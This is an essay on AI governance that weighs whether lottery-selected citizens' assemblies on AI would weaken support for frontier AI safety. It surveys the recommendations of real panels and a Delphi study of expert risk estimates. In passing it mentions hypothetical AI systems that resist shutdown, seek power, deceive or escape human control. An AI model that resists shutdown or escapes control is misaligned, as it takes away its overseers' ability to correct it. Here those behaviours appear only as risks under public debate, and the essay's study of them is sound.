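# The risk that citizens' assemblies on AI would weaken the case for AI safety

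## What citizens' assemblies are and why safety advocates might fear their verdict

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lottery to match the population, who hear evidence on a public question, deliberate and make recommendations. It is one of several kinds of lottery-selected groups called mini-publics, which also include citizens' juries, panels and deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, members answer the same survey before and after deliberating so that researchers can measure how opinions moved. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper on data governance, puts a full citizens' assembly at about 100 people deliberating over about 20 days, and the smallest councils at 15 people and a day or two. Public bodies have used such groups since the 1980s. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, by DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that promotes the method, charts 733 of them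 up to October 2023, on subjects from abortion and same-sex marriage to town planning and climate change.

AI has since joined the list, and some people who worry about catastrophe from advanced AI would like assemblies to help govern it. But an assembly's members may disagree with them. They may care more about jobs or privacy, reject a halt to AI development, or find talk of human extinction far-fetched, and opponents of AI safety policy could then quote them. The question is whether that prospect gives safety advocates a good reason to avoid assemblies.

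### From the lottery to the final vote

To select members, organisers first invite a random sample of between 2,000 and 30,000 people to volunteer. A second lottery then draws the members from the volunteers, so that the group matches the population on gender, age, place and some marker of social position such as education. *Before the Assembly*, a chapter of DemocracyNext's guide, notes that organisers sometimes match the group on attitudes to the assembly's question as well. Assemblies on AI should do this more often, because a group can match the census exactly and still include too many people who already love or dread the technology.

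Members then read briefings and question experts and campaigners. They discuss the issue, partly at small tables with trained facilitators and partly in full session, and draft recommendations in their own words. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, drew up principles for this process after studying close to 300 cases. Chwalisz's version, *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, recommends that members meet in person for at least four full days unless the organisers can justify less.

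At the end, members usually vote on each draft proposal, and organisers often look for well over a bare majority. Some proposals fail, as in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

### Who sets the question, who picks the experts, who pays

The remit is the question an assembly must answer, together with any limits on its answer. Members usually do not choose it. The OECD's *Reimagining democratic institutions* found that public decision makers had set the topics, and that most assemblies were one-off events that depended on political will. Good practice requires a neutral question in plain language, but neutral questions differ in what they allow members to consider. Members asked "How should the county use AI in its services?" have no room to consider a pause in AI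 development, as they would if asked the equally neutral "How fast should companies build more capable AI?" DemocracyNext warns organisers that the framing of the issue influences every other part of the design.

The body that wants the assembly and the organisation that runs it form a joint project team, which appoints a content group of specialists with differing views. The content group prepares the reading and the list of speakers. Under the OECD principles, members should also hear from some experts and advocates they choose themselves, so that they can fill any gaps they notice. An outside oversight group may settle disputes. *From Clicks to Consensus* cites research finding that elites had difficulty manipulating mini-publics through framing. This suggests that members may see through a slanted briefing, but they still cannot vote on a question outside the remit.

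An assembly's sponsor pays for it, its convener runs it, and a champion only calls for one. A government that orders an assembly normally sponsors it and hires a specialist organisation as convener, which works at arm's length and has the final say over process. Costs range from about 26,000 dollars for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France. A charity or a company can also be the sponsor. The OECD principles require organisers to disclose the source of funds, so a safety organisation that paid for an assembly should expect its funding to be public knowledge.

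An assembly's recommendations are usually advisory. Legal power stays with parliaments, councils and ministers, whom voters can remove, unlike assembly members chosen by lottery. The sponsoring authority therefore promises to respond to the recommendations or act on them, and in the OECD's model process it gives a reasoned response to each one. In a 2021 Sciences Po survey that DemocracyNext quotes, between 55 and 71 per cent of respondents in France, Germany, Italy and the UK thought governments should have to carry out what assemblies recommend. For now, though, assemblies have to persuade those in power. Ireland's assemblies led to referendums and new laws because politicians chose to act on their recommendations. An unwelcome verdict can likewise do damage only if somebody with power finds it convincing or convenient.

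### Frontier risk and the appeal of an assembly

Frontier risk is the risk that the most capable AI systems cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them, for instance to design a biological weapon, or because humans lose control of them. Extinction risk is the risk that such a catastrophe wipes out humanity. Safety advocates are people and groups whose main aim in AI policy is to reduce frontier risk. The measures they support range from independent testing of new models and mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents to a pause, which would halt the development of more capable AI. A pause could begin immediately, or only once a danger sign appears or rival countries agree to it. Some people in the industry now support such ideas. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for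 models to improve more slowly and promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. They also report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had urged Washington to back an international slowdown.

A slowdown would delay benefits to people, including those waiting for better medicines, and a policy that rests on the word of researchers and chief executives is easy to attack as the project of a small circle. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, makes roughly this complaint in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026). She reads the widely circulated forecast *AI 2027* as treating the public as a population for elites to protect and leaving out the question of what ordinary people want. A randomly selected assembly that heard the evidence and backed safety measures would largely answer that complaint.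 It would also be hard to dismiss as controlled by the companies. Members chosen by lot run no campaigns and raise no funds, which, according to the OECD, makes them harder for interest groups to capture. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want an assembly independent of both laboratories and governments to help set the pace of AI development.

However, most of the people who promote and design assemblies are not safety advocates. Landemore calls "doomism" a terrible organising principle and would rather have citizens say what AI is for. DemocracyNext mentions existential threats once, in a list of contested harms that also includes jobs and disinformation. Neither has any reason to steer assembly members towards frontier risk, and a convener who follows the OECD principles should not steer them at all.

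*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies suit questions of value, such as how much risk a society will bear and for what purpose, and later review of whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue would not ask an assembly to diagnose a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge, or to choose the response in an emergency, though an assembly could set in advance the limits within which officials respond. Extinction risk is hard to place in this division because estimating how likely an advanced system is to escape control is largely a technical matter, while deciding what chance of that is worth taking for the benefits is a matter of values. An assembly's verdict that the danger is not real would therefore deserve less deference than its verdict on how much danger is acceptable, though newspaper headlines would be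 unlikely to reflect the distinction.

At least one person has formally asked for a citizens' assembly on AI partly out of concern about human extinction. *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, a petition to the UK Parliament reproduced by Parallel Parliament, cites a warning by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years. The petitioner also feared the loss of millions of jobs, and wanted citizens to decide who develops AI, how, for what purposes and under which safety standards. The petition closed on 24 September 2025 with 85 signatures, short of the 10,000 needed for a government response.

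The petition was politically negligible, but it illustrates the risk of campaigning for an assembly. It said, "The government must enact all recommendations, including on regulations." If ministers had agreed and the assembly had then voted to speed AI up, the petitioner would have been bound to support that too.

### Four outcomes a safety advocate would not want

An assembly can disappoint safety advocates in several ways, which differ in how much harm they could do. Omission means that the final recommendations do not mention frontier risk. A low ranking means that they mention it but place it below other concerns. Rejection means that the assembly considers a safety policy, such as a pause, and votes against it. Dismissal means that the assembly calls extinction risk not credible or not worth attention. The four recommendations that follow are invented to test these labels.

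Suppose an assembly recommends that "a human being must be able to overrule, and if necessary switch off, any AI system that takes important decisions." An opponent might count the lack of any mention of extinction as an omission. Whether that is fair depends on the reasons the members wrote down. If they were thinking of a housing officer correcting a machine's mistake, they did leave out frontier risk. If they wrote it after an afternoon on systems that resist being shut down, they addressed loss of control in their own words. They did not reject the concern in either case. A campaigner could honestly quote the recommendation in support of mandatory off-switches, but could not honestly claim that the assembly had "recognised extinction risk". The example is plausible, since the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that Swiss residents centred their 20 proposals on privacy,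 transparency and "meaningful human control".

*"The government should deal first with job losses and with children's safety online. It should also pay for research into how people might lose control of very advanced AI."* This recommendation ranks loss of control below the other two problems, but it is also a public request to fund safety research. A safety group that had spent years asking a ministry for that funding would probably be delighted.

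*"We discussed a pause on building more powerful AI and voted against it by 61 to 39. New models should have to pass independent safety tests before release."* The members rejected one safety policy and adopted another. It would also help to know which kind of pause they voted on, since a person can oppose stopping now but be willing to stop if a test goes badly.

The invented text that illustrates dismissal is *"Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity are science fiction, and public bodies should spend no time on them."* It is the only one of the four invented texts that contradicts the reason for having frontier safety policy at all.

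Omission needs the most care because readers can easily mistake it for refusal. An assembly may leave out frontier risk because its remit excluded the subject, no speaker raised it, or time ran short. The voting rule can also cause an omission. If a convener publishes only proposals with 75 per cent support, and 60 out of 100 members back a conditional pause, the published list will leave out the pause even though a majority supported it. Only a recorded decision against a proposal counts as refusal. When an organiser follows the OECD principles and publishes the agendas, briefings and evidence, outsiders can at least check whether the subject came up.

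An assembly harms frontier safety only if it leaves safety worse off than it would have been without the assembly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. The test measured how well messages might mobilise people, not what they would conclude after several days of evidence, so it cannot predict an assembly's verdict, but it does suggest where public opinion starts. If people already put jobs and children first, an assembly that does the same has revealed that priority rather than created it, and opponents could have cited a poll to the same effect. Suppose 20 of 100 members name frontier risk among their top three concerns on the first day and 35 do on the last, but it still finishes sixth. That is a low ranking by the definition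 above, even though 15 more members now name it. An assembly would do real harm in another setting, say where a parliament was about to pass a testing law and the assembly's vote gave wavering legislators a reason to drop it.

### The worry as an argument

Put in order, the case against championing assemblies runs like this:

1. An assembly on AI will tend to end in omission, low ranking, rejection or dismissal.
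2. Such an outcome takes something away from frontier safety, whether attention, money or political support, that it would have kept without the assembly.
3. Opponents of safety policy will cite the outcome.
4. The citation will be stronger if safety advocates sponsored the assembly, because they cannot easily disown a process they paid for.
5. So safety advocates should not champion assemblies.

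The first two steps work together only if the same outcome is both likely and damaging. Step 1 is easy to satisfy if omission is enough, but step 2 is hardest to believe when the outcome is omission. Dismissal fits step 2 well, but nothing so far shows that it is common. Another weakness is that step 4 is about sponsors, while the conclusion is about champions, who carry less of the blame unless, like the British petitioner, they promise in advance to accept any verdict. The argument also leaves out the chance that an assembly backs safety measures, which has to be weighed against the risk.

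Few people have made this argument on the record, and no prominent writer appears to have set out all five steps and drawn the conclusion. A version of the first two steps has circulated in online discussion since February 2025, when the French consultancy Missions Publiques and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched a worldwide coalition for public deliberation on AI. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* describes the launch. The fear in the online discussion was that assemblies would dilute the focus on frontier safety until decision makers no longer noticed it. The accompanying advice was to offer speakers and inform the public, which is nearly the opposite of step 5.

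The clearest prediction by a named person comes from Matthew Barnett, who favours pressing ahead with AI. In June 2025, in the comments on Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked him to imagine 100 randomly chosen English speakers who spend several months with experts and then weigh faster AI against the risk that AI violently disempowers humanity. Barnett guessed that they would let development continue at about its current rate, perhaps slightly slower, with more regulation of familiar problems such as job loss and harm to children. He also guessed that a sizeable minority would insist on staying ahead of China. Such a verdict would treat violent disempowerment as a low priority and reject the case for a major slowdown. Barnett added that the exercise would be unlikely to change his own mind even if the group called for a pause.

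Barnett's forecast is one person's guess about a thought experiment, but he gave a reason for it. He expected the members to defer to experts, most of whom, he thought, held that same middling view. If members do defer, their verdict depends heavily on which experts the content group invites. The forecast is also dated, because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun calling for a slower pace themselves.

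## What assemblies and panels on AI have recommended

Barnett was guessing about a hypothetical group. Since 2023, governments, universities, campaigners and AI companies have convened real ones. Their results are the best available test of step 1 of the argument, that an assembly on AI will tend to end in omission, low ranking, rejection or dismissal. The most useful case is Swiss, because the organisers surveyed the public about its worries before the assembly began.

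### Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, brought 40 residents together for four full days over two weekends. The University of Geneva collaborated, and the centre and the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz funded the meetings. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in lottery-selected panels, designed and ran them. Members were to set out their concerns and expectations about AI and turn them into proposals for politicians and society at large. This broad remit did not rule out frontier risk.

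The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people filled in a questionnaire. The final report, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the share of respondents who were very or extremely concerned about each of six problems. Hacking and other malicious uses ranked first at 81 per cent, followed by deepfakes and disinformation at 77 and loss of privacy at 65. AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable ranked fourth at 63 per cent, ahead of job losses at 59 and biased decisions at 50.

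Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, a news summary of the project, reports that about 40 per cent of them chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. That option took only 21.3 per cent of the choices, but most respondents chose two priorities, so the share of people is higher. The other figures are consistent with this. Privacy took 36.4 per cent of the choices, and the news summary reports that 68 per cent of respondents chose it, which works out to about 1.87 choices per person. Multiplying 21.3 by 1.87 gives about 40. The same calculation shows that only about 17 per cent of respondents chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers.

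"Too powerful or uncontrollable" is a loose phrase, and some people who ticked it may have been thinking of mass surveillance or unaccountable technology companies. Still, 63 per cent ticked it, so something close to frontier risk was a mainstream worry before the assembly met. The organisers' news summary of the public's fears leaves it out, listing privacy at 65 per cent and then jobs at 59.

On the first day, Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, explained the history of AI, how it works, and the data, computing power and energy it needs. He also described existing open models and Swiss projects. Two members of the national parliament then discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. Salathé and Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss technology policy organisation, spoke on the second day. The centre lists no session on loss of control, though its account of the talks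 is brief.

By the end of the first weekend the members had sorted their concerns into eight clusters. On the third day they cut these to five by merging some and dropping one as a separate theme, though they allowed parts of it to return under other headings. The final report does not identify the dropped cluster. It could have been loss of control, which would mean the assembly considered the subject and set it aside. If it was something else, such as the environment, loss of control may never have been a cluster.

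The five surviving issues were the role of the state, access and education, work, the traceability of AI output, and responsible practices. The members wrote 20 proposals on these issues, including a federal AI office, lasting public funding for AI research, a tax on providers whose products cause lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, an independent audit body, and a task force against cybercrime. None of the proposals is about uncontrolled AI. A government that wanted to control frontier systems might well start with an audit body and a federal office, but the members gave those institutions other tasks, such as checking ethical compliance and drawing up a strategy that respects "Swiss values".

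They came closest in the preamble, which grew out of spontaneous remarks at the end of the assembly. There they ask for "limiting the autonomous decision-making capacity of AI systems" and for a relationship of control rather than dependence. They also think AI may be developing too fast for politics. A safety advocate could quote those lines in good faith. But the rest of the preamble is about keeping human friends, protecting young people from dependency and leaving everyone free not to use AI, so the members were probably thinking of daily life, not of systems that escape human control. The centre has used the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe the 20 proposals, but it describes the preamble much better.

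The four days of deliberation may not have caused the drop from 40 per cent to nothing, because the assembly included only 40 of the 734 survey respondents. Only 177 respondents were willing and able to come, and the organisers drew the members from those volunteers, balancing the group on age, sex, education and political leaning but not on attitudes to AI. People who gave up two weekends may have worried less about uncontrolled AI than people who stayed at home, or they may have worried just as much and found nothing practical to propose. Every member had answered the questionnaire, so the centre could compare those answers with what the members later wrote, but the final report contains no such comparison.

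Of the 40 members, 39 answered an exit survey, and on average they reported a more favourable view of AI than when they arrived, a statistically significant change. They did not feel steered, and rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. A person can like AI more and still want strict limits on the most powerful systems, as many safety researchers do. But a safety group that had paid for the assembly would have hoped for a different survey result.

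### Broad questions in Belgium and England

Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU law, in the first half of 2024. It used the occasion to ask its residents what the EU should do about AI. The government sent 16,200 invitations, and 60 people met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April. *Bürgerrat*, a German website about citizens' assemblies, lists the panel's nine key messages in *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024).

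The panel wanted AI to assist workers without replacing them, and schools to teach its responsible use. It suggested taxing AI profits, exploring a universal income and making polluters pay for AI's use of energy and materials. It also wanted the law to treat deepfakes as "high risk", which the EU's AI Act does not do. The panel asked for more AI in two of its nine messages. In one, it praised AI's "exceptional opportunities" for science and called for investment to stop researchers leaving for the United States. In the other, it said the EU must invest and act swiftly to stay competitive and end its dependence on foreign systems.

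In its ninth message, the panel wanted humans to stay in the decision-making process generally, and to keep ultimate control in defence to avoid serious errors. Military AI could cause a catastrophe, so this is closer to frontier risk than any of the 20 Swiss proposals. The members did not develop the point, and when they called for international agreements in the eighth message, they named ethics, climate and social justice as the subjects.

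The People's Panel on AI had a much better chance to hear about frontier risk. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, brought together 11 people from across England in the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where governments and companies met mainly to discuss the dangers of frontier systems. The panel followed the summit, questioned experts and attended the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside it. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies) lists the seven recommendations the panel presented at the end of the week. The first was a global governing body for AI, made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments. The others included a central role for citizens in British AI policy, training for workers, public awareness and a continuing national conversation. Under transparency, the panel suggested a version of an aircraft's black box for AI models,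 which outsiders could open when a model goes wrong.

None of the seven recommendations mentions catastrophe. Yet when the same 11 people reviewed the summit, they said they had wanted to hear more about "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction", as well as climate, the harm social media does now and the power of technologists. They were also glad that the governments' joint declaration had acknowledged the importance of AI safety. So the members took at least one form of frontier risk seriously but left it out of their recommendations. Eleven people are too few to represent England, but the recommendations alone would give readers the wrong idea of what these 11 thought.

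### A thousand Americans rank the risks

People ranked frontier risk fairly high in the one exercise that asked them to compare it directly with other worries. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the census on age, gender, income and region. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the results and respond to them. Over two weeks, participants saw pairs of statements online about what would make AI safe for the public, and picked the one in each pair that mattered more to them. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) scores each statement based on how often it won. The exercise was closer to an unusual opinion poll than to an assembly, because participants didn't hear from experts or deliberate, apart from six who later joined a discussion with OpenAI.

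Participants voted on 136 statements, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by other participants. The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked the categories by average score. "Advanced AI", which held ten statements about dangers such as AI agents taking over or developing survival instincts, came sixth. The top three categories (oversight, understanding and governance) were about how to handle risks in general. Among the 11 categories that named a kind of harm, "Advanced AI" came third, behind misuse and unreliable performance. It ranked above bias and above the category that covered jobs, inequality and the environment. Misuse, the highest-ranked harm, included biological weapons as well as scams and disinformation, so it also covered some frontier risks.

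Strictly, this is a low ranking, but not the kind that safety advocates fear, since the familiar rivals for attention came lower still.

A demanding policy scored much lower than the worry behind it. The statement that AI models are dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons" came third from bottom, with 35 against 67 for the winner. Participants did not favour deregulation either, since a call to scrap regulations and let AI run wild came last, with 20. A low score means only that people usually preferred the statement shown beside it, not that they opposed the proposal. Participants who wanted to go further than regulation had no way to register that view. One submitted a statement that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all, but the organisers removed it, saying they could not act on it.

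The organisers, not the participants, then wrote six recommendations. They asked companies to monitor AI after release, test for overreliance, show that they enforce their usage policies, share data on how people use AI, educate the public and hold more public forums. An appendix suggests testing models for power-seeking behaviour, which would have addressed the worry about AI takeover, but the six recommendations don't include it. If the report were treated as an assembly's verdict, that verdict would lack such a test, even though the public's own ranking gave no reason to leave it out.

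### Panels with no room for frontier risk

The remit limited other assemblies from the start. The US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, despite its name, considered ordinary AI systems. George Washington University's *Public Opinion on AI* says the assembly's members were asked to assess risk, responsibility and potential harm in four uses of AI: administration, health, internet search and face recognition. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, organised the assembly with the Center for New Democratic Processes. Its 40 members, randomly selected residents of 21 states, met by video over eight days, in October 2023 according to Brookings.

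Eight computer scientists and ethicists gave evidence. Most members concluded that government agencies and courts, not developers, should decide who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) adds that members came to regard a violation of human or civil rights as a serious harm even when the system is "technically correct". More members wanted to hold developers and deploying organisations responsible than wanted to hold individual users responsible. They did not discuss whether developers should be liable for a catastrophe, but a safety advocate could build on their view, because developer liability would apply to a catastrophe as well as to a wrong diagnosis.

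In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on Colorado's law on AI and consumers. It recruited 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the law deals with algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not generative AI. The discussion therefore covered work, health care, housing, consumer rights and the legal duties of companies. A deliberative poll produces survey answers, not recommendations, so the results leave out any subject that wasn't on the questionnaire, even if people discussed it in their small groups.

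The lab's next poll, a month later, came closer to the subject but did not address it. It was about AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf, and 503 people in the United States and India took part. The partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and non-profit groups vetted the briefing materials for balance. But Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Participants liked agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if a person had to give final approval, which is human control over individual actions such as a bank transfer. If the companies had asked how much independence they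 should be allowed to give an agent at all, participants would have been discussing loss of control.

Companies' earlier forums were about their own products. At Meta's first public forum with Stanford, in 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries considered harassment in virtual reality. Landemore lists two more, in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 people, on topics such as chatbots' openness with users, cultural sensitivity and how long to keep data.

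The best-documented case of assembly members pushing against a narrow question comes from Snohomish County, Washington. The county council backed an assembly after local reporters revealed that city employees in the state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. Civic Genius, a programme of the National Civic League, ran it over three weekends in spring 2026. Members were asked how the county government should use AI, if at all. The public radio station KNKX had a reporter there, and its *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) counts 29 members, not the 40 that New America gives. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* puts the work at around 40 hours and says the council had promised beforehand to respond.

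Some members had come wanting to do more. Hillary Moralez told KNKX that she had hoped to "basically just stop everything", and had learned that this was "completely not an option". Jessica Rhodes complained that the facilitators brought the group back to the subject whenever somebody raised the environmental impact of data centres. Rhodes and a few others wrote a list of environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some discussion the facilitators agreed to print it as an appendix. A member who cared about extinction could presumably have tried the same thing, but it seems that none did.

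Thirty-five recommendations reached the 80 per cent support needed to pass. Members wanted the county to tell residents when they are dealing with AI, to have humans make all final decisions, and to set up an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county staff. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or types of job, failed with 79 per cent. If all 29 members voted, it got 23 votes, one short of the threshold. Jobs were nearly left off the list along with frontier risk, although safety advocates tend to assume that jobs will displace frontier risk. The final report also includes several dozen proposals that won between 50 and 80 per cent, under the label "broad support".

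### Groups that anyone could join

Some public exercises on AI are open to everyone instead of selecting participants by lottery. In May 2026 California invited all residents to give their views on AI through its online programme, Engaged California. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes that drew the most support. Participants wanted companies to answer for the damage their AI does, safeguards for residents and nature against AI's demand for resources, and rules on where and how people can use AI safely. The third theme could include frontier risk, but the suggestions from individual participants were about data centres, testing for bias before release and opening up the companies' "black box". People who join such a programme already have something to say about AI, yet catastrophe was not a leading theme even among them.

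Project Save the World, a peace organisation, recruited a group that was more willing to talk about AI risk. Its "AI Risk Inquiry" ran for five weeks from late October 2025, during which participants read articles and watched videos by AI experts. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the organisers could not select participants by lottery. Fifteen people paid to register and eight joined the last session, including three Russian emigrants, a Californian naturalist and an Indian engineer who had walked across 51 countries for peace.

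Metta Spencer, who chaired, asked whether AI poses a serious threat to humanity, and the group agreed that it does or could. Alexey Prokhorenko, an interpreter, thought that even a risk of 2 or 5 per cent was too high. Spencer later asked how worried they were that machines might escape human control, to the point of human extinction. Rose Dyson, a Canadian scholar of media violence, replied, "We should be very worried." Spencer had left a pause off the list of questions because Spencer thought many of the people most alarmed about AI had given up hope of stopping it, but now raised the idea anyway. Prokhorenko answered that a pause might be needed, but doubted that everyone would observe one, since AI development is harder to detect than nuclear weapons.

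Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) lists the group's nine recommendations. To keep AI under human control, the group called for systems that defer to human preferences and avoid irreversible actions, drawing on Hinton and two other eminent researchers who have warned of catastrophe, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It also backed international "red lines" with penalties for crossing them. The members would "ideally" halt development until designers had built in protections for human control, but they called this "unrealistic" because important projects already depend on AI.

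The inquiry was very receptive to the case for AI safety, but it did not recommend a pause. Little can be concluded from this, because the chair had just told eight people that many supporters of a pause had given up on the idea. The inquiry also differed from the lottery-selected panels in its question, reading material and membership, so it is unclear which of these differences led it to include frontier risk in its recommendations.

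### The results sorted by outcome

The table sorts each result under the four outcomes. The last two rows are the groups that anyone could join.

| Process | Size and length | Did the question leave room for frontier risk? | Closest approach to it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 people, four days | Yes | Preamble asks for limits on AI's autonomous decisions | Omission from the 20 proposals |
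| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 people, three weekends | Yes | Human control of AI in defence | Omission |
| People's Panel on AI, England, 2023 | 11 people, one week | Yes | Wanted to hear more about AI as a weapon of mass destruction | Omission from the seven recommendations |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,000 people, two weeks online, no deliberation | Yes | AI takeover sixth of 15 categories | Low ranking, but above jobs and bias |
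| US assembly on high-risk AI, 2023 | 40 people, eight days | No | Developers accountable for harm | Omission |
| Stanford poll on Colorado's law, 2025 | 254 people | No | None | Omission |
| Stanford forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 people | Barely | Human approval before an agent completes an action | Omission |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 people, three weekends | No | Humans make all final decisions | Omission |
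| Engaged California, 2026 | Open to all residents | Yes | Rules for safe use | Omission from the three main themes |
| AI Risk Inquiry, 2025 | 15 registered, five weeks | Yes, it was the subject | Design for human control; international red lines | Frontier risk included; a pause "ideal" but "unrealistic" |

Of the eight processes that were not open to everyone, seven ended in omission and one in a low ranking. None rejected a safety policy or dismissed extinction risk. Step 1 of the argument is therefore true so far, but almost entirely because omissions count towards it. We can learn very little about members' views from four of the seven omissions, because the organisers had asked about something else. The other three came from the Swiss, Belgian and English panels, which had 111 members in all. Each had a broad question and came close to the subject without making a recommendation about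 it. These three cases give safety advocates enough reason to plan for the same result from the next broad assembly, but they are too few to estimate its probability.

Barnett's prediction was about people who had to weigh faster AI against the danger of losing control of it. No organiser appears to have asked a lottery-selected group to weigh that trade-off, or asked one directly about extinction risk or a pause. Landemore and Tang want an assembly that would have to weigh it, but in September 2026 this was still a proposal. They argue that rival companies and governments would slow down together if each could check that the others were doing so and all trusted the same witness.

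## Why frontier risk can drop out of the final recommendations

The Swiss, Belgian and English panels all had room to discuss frontier risk, but none made a recommendation about it. The members may have thought other problems more pressing. But a subject that members care about can also drop out of the recommendations because of the wording of the question, the choice of speakers, the powers of the government they are advising or the way they vote. If one of these was the cause, step 1 of the argument holds only for assemblies run in the same way, and the omission is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

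### A question about purpose and a question about risk

In August 2026 Landemore proposed a worldwide consultation on AI in three tiers. Companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would condense the answers into a draft that most people could accept. In the second tier, people would discuss and revise the draft in live online groups. If time allowed, local and national assemblies would follow, and a global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the text. Landemore agrees that world leaders must protect people from extinction, but thinks that "the enormous question of what AI is for" underlies that concern.

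People who are asked what they want AI to do for them will probably think of their work, their health and their children. They would have to think about catastrophe if they were asked what chance of it they would accept in return for faster medical progress. Landemore's question about what AI should never do is more promising for safety advocates, since "escape human control" is an obvious answer, but that answer could still get lost in the summary. Landemore warns that current models tend to compress the world's moral diversity, and the draft would keep only what a large share of people endorse. Anyone who wanted to restore a lost concern would have to do so in a later tier. The assembly that Landemore proposed a month later would decide how fast frontier AI should advance, so its members could hardly avoid discussing frontier risk.

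No organiser appears to have given two similar assemblies different remits and compared the results, so the evidence is indirect. A broad remit works like a survey question without prompts. Polls cited in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* find that around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI when a pollster raises it. But in a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents who ranked problems without prompting put AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The same difference may have appeared in Switzerland, where 63 per cent of survey respondents were very or extremely concerned about uncontrollable AI when the questionnaire named it, but the list the 40 members later wrote themselves did not include it.

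*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey experiment that made people in seven countries, including the United States, China and India, weigh safety against speed. It used a conjoint survey, in which respondents compare policies that differ in several features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. People generally put safety ahead of innovation. "Safety" meant public safety in general, and respondents did not deliberate, so this is weak evidence about how people would weigh extinction risk. Still, it suggests that a remit that sets safety against speed would not necessarily go badly for safety advocates.

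### A handful of speakers from a divided field

Members of a four-day assembly hear only a few experts, and AI experts disagree about which risks matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) measured this disagreement with a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant something like more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses.

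The experts gave dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, an average 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. They gave cyberattacks and weapons 21 per cent, and AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes about 17 per cent. That last figure fell to 9 per cent if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. A safety advocate could use these figures, but a balanced briefing would add that, with the same precautions, the experts put environmental harm at 12 per cent and inequality and unemployment at 11. An assembly member who read the whole study could therefore put jobs ahead of loss of control and cite the experts in support.

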